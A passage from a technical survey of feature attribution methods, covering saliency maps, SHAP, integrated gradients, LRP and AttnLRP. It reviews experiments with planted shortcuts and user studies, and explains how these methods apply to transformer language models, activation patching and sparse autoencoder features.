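They also expected the share to rise during training, as the network came to rely on the alteration. Only SHAP showed this consistently, and only for watermarks. SHAP also gave more credit to watermarks in larger type, the opposite of what a user needs when looking for artefacts that are hard to see.

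A version of the test on beer reviews gave a worse result. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to the reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were random, the network must have used the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Some researchers use attention weights as attributions, but the articles received only 8.6% of the network's attention weights, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

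*AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic test environment, which gives more control over what the right answer is. According to the paper, though, such settings may look primitive compared with real data.

### A digit next to a meaningless square

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains the same square pattern whatever the label. The digit appears at the top or the bottom at random.

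The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call the error "feature leakage", because the map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. To test this explanation, they trained new networks on images where the digit was always at the top. The gradient maps then highlighted only the digit. These networks were right only about 55% of the time when the digit was at the bottom, so they had hardly learned to read digits there.

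A smaller version shows how leakage arises. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and all the others are zero. A model can classify every input correctly with the score

S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

The gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, whichever of the five holds the signal. It correctly shows that changing any of the five would change the score, but not which of them produced the score for this input. Gradient times input does show this, because the other four numbers are zero. Shah and colleagues prove that a similar pattern can occur in an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer.

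The sum is also easy to attack. If the signal is +1 and an attacker may move each number by 0.35, lowering all five changes the score from 1 to −0.75. A robust model could instead ignore any value between −0.35 and 0.35. Its gradient would be zero at the four empty positions, so only the signal would stand out. In the experiment, an adversarially trained network with one hidden layer did highlight only the signal.

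Multiplying by the input doesn't solve the problem for the two-block images, because the square pattern isn't blank. Integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted both blocks in ordinary networks. In one type of network, LRP sometimes highlighted only the square.

The occlusion result suggests that the right answer is less certain than it looks. Occlusion measures changes in the score, so covering parts of the square must have changed the score, even if the predicted label stayed the same. A person learns nothing about the label from the square, but the network's score may still depend on it slightly. Rescaling a map for display can make such small effects look large.

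Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on ordinary images. They trained one new network on only the highest-ranked pixels of each image and another on only the lowest-ranked ones. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy when the researchers kept less than 40% of each image. For adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy. As in other tests that rely on retraining, the new networks may use different features from the original.

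### Shortcuts that the user doesn't know about

A map would be most valuable to an engineer who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation with hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. A network counted as faulty if adding the shortcut to images from other classes made it predict the marked class more than 85% of the time. It counted as normal if none of the three shortcuts had this effect more than 10% of the time.

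The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched a mask of the tag, measured by SSIM. A useful method's maps should match the mask well for the faulty network and poorly for the normal one.

| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, normal | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
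| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they matched the mask almost as well when the network ignored the tag. For dogs, the gradient map matched the mask better when the network ignored the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound network. One possible cause is that a tag has sharp edges, which show up in many maps whatever the network has learned. SSIM may also exaggerate the problem, because it counts two blank areas as identical and most of the mask is blank.

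None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. A blur adds no object that a map could outline, and highlights on the background don't show that the model relies on its sharpness.

To imitate a user who doesn't know about the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps for images that didn't contain the shortcut. Guided backpropagation maps were fairly similar, with SSIM values of 0.64 to 0.75 for the tag. For the other three methods the values were 0.32 to 0.42, so those maps differed. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut. This is reasonable, since a user can't tell from two differing maps what caused the difference, and she usually has only one network.

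No faithful map can pass this part of the test by marking the tag, also because the images don't contain one. The choice of images therefore matters as much as the method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Even then, a person might not notice or understand a difference that a statistical test can detect.

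### What people did with the maps

The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend the network for sale.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
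|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The table gives median ratings. Participants most clearly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. Opinions on the network that relied on backgrounds varied more, and some people still recommended it. Most participants noticed that its maps didn't highlight what they expected, and the median fell by two points with two of the three methods. The abstract's claim that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions" therefore seems too strong for this shortcut.

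The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. A randomly chosen group learned in advance about possible shortcuts. In a control condition, people saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

| What participants saw | Not told, normal | Not told, faulty | Told, normal | Told, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
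| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images with the most influence on the prediction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who had not been told about shortcuts. SmoothGrad lowered their median rating of the faulty network to 3, compared with 4 in the control condition, a difference the paper marks as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the maps made people less confident in the network without leading them to reject it. Only people who knew about the shortcuts and saw TCAV scores gave a median rating below 3. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as a tag, so users can't find a shortcut with it unless they have already thought of that shortcut.

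Other studies tested whether maps help people work with a classifier. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had people classify ImageNet photographs and dog breeds with a network's help, using both ordinary images and ones altered to fool the network. Overall, maps helped no more than showing the most similar training images. On dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the network alone, though the maps may not be the cause, because people may also overrule correct predictions when they have no map. Automatic scores for the maps did not reliably predict how well the human and the network did together, so a method that scores well on a removal test may still help people little.

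Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 participants and three realistic scenarios. How much a given method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios. They recommend developing explanations that provide a different kind of information instead of only refining the maps.

Galinkin describes an experiment in which Arora, Pruthi and colleagues asked people to edit hotel reviews so that a BERT model became less confident but a human reader would still understand the opinion. LIME and integrated gradients did not help them, but a linear model trained to imitate BERT's predictions did, probably because its weights describe how words affect the model in general. An attribution covers only one review, and a word's effect can change when someone edits the sentence around it.

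The same difficulty arises when people have to predict a model's answers. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. A map can show that the evidence is in a dog's head without showing whether the network responded to the ears, the fur or the colour, which people need to know to predict its next answer.

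People may also trust explanations too easily. Galinkin cites experiments in which users tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random, and a study in which data scientists relied too much on tools such as SHAP. A misleading map can therefore be worse than no map if it persuades people to accept a wrong prediction.

### When maps do reveal a fault

Despite these failures, attribution methods have uncovered real shortcuts, such as the horse classifier's reliance on a photographer's tag. The tag was visible, covered a small area and appeared in the pictures the researchers examined. Anyone can also see that a line of text has nothing to do with horses. Similarly, the maps in Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 demonstration of LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

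*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a network with a planted link between blue sky and aeroplanes. Integrated gradients highlighted both the aeroplane and the sky. A version that averages squared attributions over noisy copies of the image highlighted mainly the sky, which would make the fault easier to notice. But squared maps matched the background mask very poorly in the birds-and-dogs experiment, so success with one planted background doesn't guarantee success with another.

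Other shortcuts can be harder to spot in an attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. If a scanner leaves traces all over an image, there may be no distinct area to highlight, and even a radiologist might not recognise the traces as irrelevant. It is easier to find such a fault by comparing the network's accuracy across scanners, if there is a record of which scanner took each image.

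Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before relying on its maps. Developers would use data like their own to train a network that has to use a known feature, then check whether the method marks that feature. The planted features should include something faint or spread out, such as a blur, because a method that detects a large watermark may still miss the faults that are hardest to see. Developers should also run the test on a normal network to see how often the method raises a false alarm.

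## Attribution in language models

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The input features are also tokens. Unlike pixel values, tokens cannot change by small amounts, so the gradient with respect to a token does not exist. Methods therefore compute the gradient with respect to the token's embedding and combine the results into one number per token. Gradient times input and integrated gradients add up their products over all the numbers in the embedding. The plain gradient has no products to add, so users usually take the size of the gradient vector, which loses the sign.

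### Which output to explain

A language model makes a new prediction for every token it generates, whereas an image classifier typically makes one per image. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Explaining a 200-token answer means explaining 200 of these scores, one for each token in the answer.

To explain the whole answer at once, we can use its log probability, which is a sum over the tokens. If p is the prompt and r the response, then

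log P(r | p) = Σₜ log P(rₜ | p, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

For a linear method such as integrated gradients, the attributions for the individual output tokens add up to the attribution for the whole response. But each generated token becomes part of the input for the next one. If a model answers "Paris, the capital of France", much of the attribution for "France" may go to "Paris", which the model also generated. The total for a prompt word leaves out its indirect effect on "France" through "Paris", because the calculation holds the earlier part of the answer fixed.

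Someone who finds a mistake usually wants to know why the model wrote this token and not that one. Yin and Neubig proposed contrastive explanations for this purpose in 2022. The score is the difference between two logits:

S = logit(token written) − logit(alternative)

Anything that raises both logits equally cancels in their difference, including the constant shift across all logits that softmax removes. A difference of 1 makes the first token about 2.7 times as probable as the second.

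### Three methods on one prompt

Suppose a model continues the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". To explain why it did not write "is", let S be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

Integrated gradients moves the embeddings of all five words together from a baseline, such as vectors of zeros, to their real values. It then adds up the products within each embedding to get one attribution per word. The five attributions should add up to S for the prompt minus S for the baseline.

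Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a substitute and records the drop in S as that word's attribution. Choosing a substitute is harder for a word than for part of a photograph. Most current chat models learn only to continue text, so they have no mask token that stands for a missing word. Deleting "keys" leaves an ungrammatical phrase and shifts the positions of later words. Replacing it with "key" keeps the phrase natural, but the drop measures only the effect of the plural.

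Layer-wise relevance propagation runs the model once on the original prompt, sets the relevance at the output to S, propagates it backward through the layers, and sums the relevance that reaches each word's embedding. The backward pass needs rules for layers that the image networks of 2015 did not have.

### Where naive propagation breaks

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which combine ordinary layers with attention and normalization. In an attention layer, each position in the text collects information from other positions by computing Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a vector of values from position i and aᵢ is an attention weight. The weights come from comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position i, then applying softmax so that they add up to 1. A normalization layer divides the numbers at one position by their overall size.

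Gradient times input equals the basic propagation rule in ReLU networks, but in language models, normalization stops its attributions from adding up to the score. Suppose a layer receives the numbers 3 and 4 and divides both by the root of their mean square, 3.54. The first output is 0.85. If that output is the score, gradient times input gives 0.54 to the first number and −0.54 to the second, which add up to zero. The sum is zero for every input, because doubling both numbers leaves the output unchanged. Llama models normalize just before they compute the logits, so at that layer gradient times input always adds up to almost exactly zero, whatever the score is.

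In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed fixing this by treating the divisor as a constant. The first number then gets a relevance of 0.85 and the second gets 0, so relevance is conserved. But the rule ignores that raising the second number would increase the divisor and lower the score.

Gradient times input counts relevance twice in attention, where a weight multiplies a value. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2, but the method assigns 2 to each factor, for a total of 4. Ali and colleagues avoid this by treating the weight as a constant and assigning all the relevance to the value. No relevance then reaches the queries and keys, so the map can't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

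AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives half of the relevance to each factor. The weight's half then has to pass through softmax, for which AttnLRP uses gradient times input. If xᵢ is the number that softmax turns into the weight aᵢ, this gives

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ × Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

Propagating relevance through softmax does not conserve it. Softmax outputs equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, and the relevance of those weights cannot be assigned to any input, so it is lost, as the relevance of a bias is.

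| Operation | Gradient × input | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Shares add up to zero | Divisor held constant | Divisor held constant |
| Attention weight × value | Full amount to each | All to the value | Half to each |
| Softmax | Slope | Not reached | Slope |
| Activation function | Slope | Relevance passes unchanged | Relevance passes unchanged |

Normalization also makes integrated gradients harder to compute. In the example with 3 and 4, the output is 0.85 at every point on the line after the baseline (0, 0), so the whole rise happens right at the baseline. The sum over steps is therefore zero, however many steps we add. In a full transformer the effect is weaker because part of the signal bypasses each normalization layer, but a user should still check that the attributions add up to the change in S.

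### Can the methods find the subject of a verb?

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested the rules on 29,000 natural sentences like the one about the keys. For each sentence, they explained the logit of the verb form the model chose minus that of the other form. They counted a map as correct if one of its two highest-rated tokens belonged to the verb's subject. The table shows how often the maps were correct. ALTI-Logit is a related method that follows contributions through the attention layers but not the ordinary ones.

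| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On the Llama models, the most recent of the group, AttnLRP was clearly the best, and the plain gradient was barely better than random numbers. On GPT-2, AttnLRP did worse than both related methods. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the ranking changes between model families with such similar components. AttnLRP therefore may not be the best choice for a new model.

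The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb form does so by using the subject. A model could instead rely on another plural word nearby, and a faithful map would then get a low score. The test left out integrated gradients and SmoothGrad because both have settings that a user can't tune without knowing the right answer. Several members of the team had developed LRP and AttnLRP.

Benchmarks like this one are also easy to get wrong. An earlier version took the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. On a measure based on the rank of the subject, ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 after the correction.

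### Explaining real mistakes

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, asked whether AttnLRP can explain mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. They collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters). The tasks were following instructions (IFEval), solving mathematics problems (MATH), writing code (EvalPlus) and acting as an agent with tools (GAIA2), where inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

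A contrastive explanation needs two tokens: the first wrong token in the answer and an alternative that puts the answer back on a correct course when it replaces the wrong one. Four large language models proposed the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked the proposals. Only 17% to 21% of the failures in three of the benchmarks, and 41% of those in MATH, had such a pair. The rest often lacked one because no single token could correct the answer.

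One prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. Tan and colleagues explained the logit of the comma minus the logit of "and". The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, but it received no negative relevance in this model, though it did in the 4-billion-parameter model.

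Tan and colleagues report that the map of the input was enough to reveal a cause in most cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and GAIA2. Most often, the model gave too little weight to an important token, as with "commas". In a detailed analysis of 57 cases from the benchmarks other than GAIA2, the map was enough in 34. If that rate held for all the cases that passed the filter, a map would explain roughly one failure in eight.

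When the input map was uninformative, the researchers traced how relevance moved between layers. One prompt told the model to repeat a request first and then answer with names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request but then wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of the opening brackets. Both tokens had strong support in the input. In the trace, support for the brackets rose above support for "First" in layer 16 but fell below it again in later layers. This describes how the model arrived at the wrong token, but it doesn't explain why support shifted back to it in the later layers.

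Many mathematical mistakes remained unexplained even then. In one, the model had to give the next digit after "1.4" in the value of 1.0175²⁰, which is about 1.41, and it chose 0. No word in the prompt causes this kind of error. Tan and colleagues expect that explaining it would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

The count of informative maps depends on judgement. Two annotators sorted the cases and at first agreed on only 71% of those from IFEval, 50% from MATH and 47% from EvalPlus. After they discussed the categories, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%. They also had to decide which words should have mattered, so a map could count as informative because it matched a plausible explanation of the mistake.

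A masking test gives more direct evidence. For 60 failures, the researchers masked input tokens in order of attribution until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the older LRP rules and 3.7 with the plain gradient. With the gradient, masking also failed to change the prediction in 3.3% of cases. The ranking is consistent with the results for Llama, but the test had no random ranking for comparison. It also counted any changed prediction as a success, even if the new token was wrong too.

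Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On the mistakes that larger models corrected, the relevance of the instructions, the task and the earlier answer all became negative, meaning they counted against the wrong token. They take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons, but much of this pattern follows from the method. The relevances roughly add up to the logit difference, which is negative whenever a model prefers the right token, so their total had to fall for any corrected mistake. How the fall divides between the instructions and other text is more informative, because the method does not determine it.

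### Deletion tests that keep the same number of words

Tests that delete words have another problem when the number of deleted words depends on the attribution method. In a "soft" deletion test from 2024, a word with an attribution of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text, and the test replaces the embeddings of deleted words with zeros. A method scores well for sufficiency if the model's predictions change little when the test keeps the important words, and for comprehensiveness if they change a lot when it removes them.

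Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can improve its sufficiency score by giving every word a high attribution score. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency score of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089.

They correct this by raising all the attributions to a power. Squaring 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the expected share of words kept from 50% to about 36% without changing how the words rank. For each method, they find the power that keeps a chosen share of the words, repeat this for shares from 5% to 95%, and average the results.

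Huang and Chan compared eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which generate text from left to right. On the corrected sufficiency test, all eight beat random attributions on average, but seven of them scored within 0.02 of one another on each model. For short film reviews with Llama, most methods beat random attributions only when at least half of the words were kept. Either the model needs that much context to do the task or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order, but the study does not determine which.

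Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own method, had the best average comprehensiveness for both models. It combines gradients with a measure of how well each word's key matches the current query. For one model, it scored 0.919, compared with 0.887 for the next best method. This lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which scores were up to eight times as high as on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would fall behind three other methods, including raw attention weights. For the other model, it scored 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random attributions.

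The comparison may also understate how well integrated gradients performs, since Huang and Chan ran it with only 16 steps. The corrected test is fairer because it keeps the same number of words, but the altered text is still out-of-distribution. The test sets embeddings to zero, a replacement that did badly in Hase and colleagues' experiments because the models had never seen it.

### Averaging over every possible word

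Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid blank words altogether. To remove a token, they let it take every value in the vocabulary and weight each value by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. The attribution of the token at position i is

Aᵢ = log P(r | p) − log Σᵥ P(v | rest of p) × P(r | p with v at position i)

In the sentence about the cabinet, the sum would run over every possible token in the place of "keys", including "key", "door" and "keys" itself. The language model supplies all the probabilities, so the method needs no second model and has no settings to choose. The result differs from ordinary occlusion when the model can guess a word from its context. For example, "States" in "the United States of America" would get an attribution near zero, because the prompt contains almost as much information without it.

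A negative attribution means that other tokens would have made the response more probable. One prompt began with "Passage" and asked when the Cassini probe was launched. A small Llama model gave the right year but added a confused remark about grammar. The second half of "Passage" had a negative attribution, and replacing it to make the response more probable would have turned the word into something closer to "Sentence". When the researchers made that change, the answer became more coherent. The edit confirms that the word affected the response, though it is only one example.

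Shilpika and colleagues compared their method with gradient times input, a gradient version of SHAP, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent, which replaces words with plausible alternatives from a second model. They used six language models and seven prompts, and report that their method was usually better than the others or close to them on four tests of faithfulness. This is weak evidence for a general ranking, because the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, seven prompts can't represent ordinary use, and the results appear only as charts.

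The computation is also heavy, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and must evaluate about 50,000 versions of the text to attribute a single word. Newer models often have larger vocabularies. Shilpika and colleagues suggest that summing over only the most probable tokens would avoid much of this computation, but they have not yet tested it.

### Attribution to parts of the network

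We can also ask which parts of the network produced an output. The parts that receive the numbers may be single neurons, whole layers or attention heads, the units in an attention layer that each compute their own set of weights. The most direct test is activation patching. For the cabinet example it works like this:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinet", and store the output of every head in both runs.
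2. Repeat the first run, but give one head the output it had in the second.
3. Record how much the preference for "are" over "is" falls.
4. Repeat for every other head.

This takes a separate run for every component, and a large model has thousands of heads and far more neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a is a component's output in the first run and a′ its output in the second, the estimated change in S is

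(a′ − a) · ∂S/∂a

This is gradient times input with the second run as the baseline, so it also fails where the score has levelled off. Averaging the gradient at several points between a and a′ turns it into integrated gradients. Relevance patching (RelP), a method from 2025, keeps the difference a′ − a but replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP's propagation rules, so it needs no intermediate points between the two runs.

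The table shows some of Arora and colleagues' results for rankings of attention heads and ordinary layers. The score measures how well the model still does a task when only the highest-ranked components keep working, so higher is better. In the last task, the model has to identify which of two people in a sentence received something.

| Method | Subject and verb (4 tasks) | Arithmetic (4 tasks) | Science questions | Names |
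|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.10 to 1.27 | 0.91 to 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| Gradient × input | 1.10 to 1.26 | 0.14 | 1.18 | 0.65 |
| AttnLRP | 1.09 to 1.25 | 0.72 to 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.30 |

On grammar, the three methods perform almost equally, so the extra computation for integrated gradients brings almost no benefit. On arithmetic, gradient times input falls to 0.14 in all four tasks, a drop that testing only on grammar would not have revealed.

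Arras and colleagues suggested that methods such as AttnLRP, which were better than gradients at finding important words, might also be better at locating important components. AttnLRP was much better than gradient times input on arithmetic and names, but integrated gradients scored higher than AttnLRP on all ten tasks. Two methods that search directly for the best set of components did better still on the science questions, with scores of 1.33 and 1.71, though not on every task.

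### Learned features and their measured effects

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes attributions to them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activity as a long list of learned features, most of which are zero for any given text. Many of these features respond to one recognisable topic or tone.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attributions identify the learned features that affect a model. They used GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. On top of these, they trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They calculated each feature's average attribution to the probe's output over 2,000 sentences. They then raised each of 116 features in turn inside GPT-2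 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

The table shows rank correlations between the attributions and these measured effects. "Size" ignores the signs, and "direction" includes them.

| Probe | Method | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input (identical) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
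| Small network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The attributions were weakly related to how much a feature mattered and showed no reliable relation to whether it made the model's output more positive or more negative. The methods agreed much more closely with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they are faithful.

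The result for direction has a simpler explanation than a failure of SHAP, at least for the linear probe. There, a feature's average attribution equals

weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the background sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is close to zero and its sign is mostly chance. Multiplying the weights by this difference largely randomizes their signs, even though the weights alone predicted the direction quite well. Attributions for single sentences avoid this problem and predicted direction better than the averages, but the correlations were still only about 0.1.

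The attributions also explain the probe's output, while the effects are measured in GPT-2's own output. A feature may help a probe recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful". Low correlations could therefore reflect a difference between the probe and the model. The study covers one old model, one layer and one task, so it is more a warning about a common procedure than a measurement of how well SHAP works in general.

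Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to test whether the attributions could identify the features whose activation had changed. When they added a phrase with a clear sentiment, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, this fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the deleted word's features are inactive in the edited sentence, which leaves little for an attribution to mark. Attribution maps of photographs had the same difficulty with a missing watermark.

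### Models trained for attribution

Developers can also train a model on text with masked words, as Madsen and colleagues did with Steerling-8B. A user of such a model can find out how much "keys" contributes to "are" by masking "keys" and comparing the logits, without using a vector of zeros or trying 50,000 replacements.

Training with masked text requires a new training run and may make the model somewhat less capable. Hase and colleagues' classifiers lost little accuracy on normal text, but the benchmark results for Steerling-8B don't isolate the effect of masking. A developer could measure that effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with masked text and one without.

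Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how many explanations people need. Averaging over the vocabulary leaves the model unchanged but repeats the heavy computation for every word, while masked training does most of the computation once. Masked training also prepares the model only for altered text. Patching a head or raising a learned feature can still produce internal activity that never occurred in training, so attributions to heads and features need their own tests.
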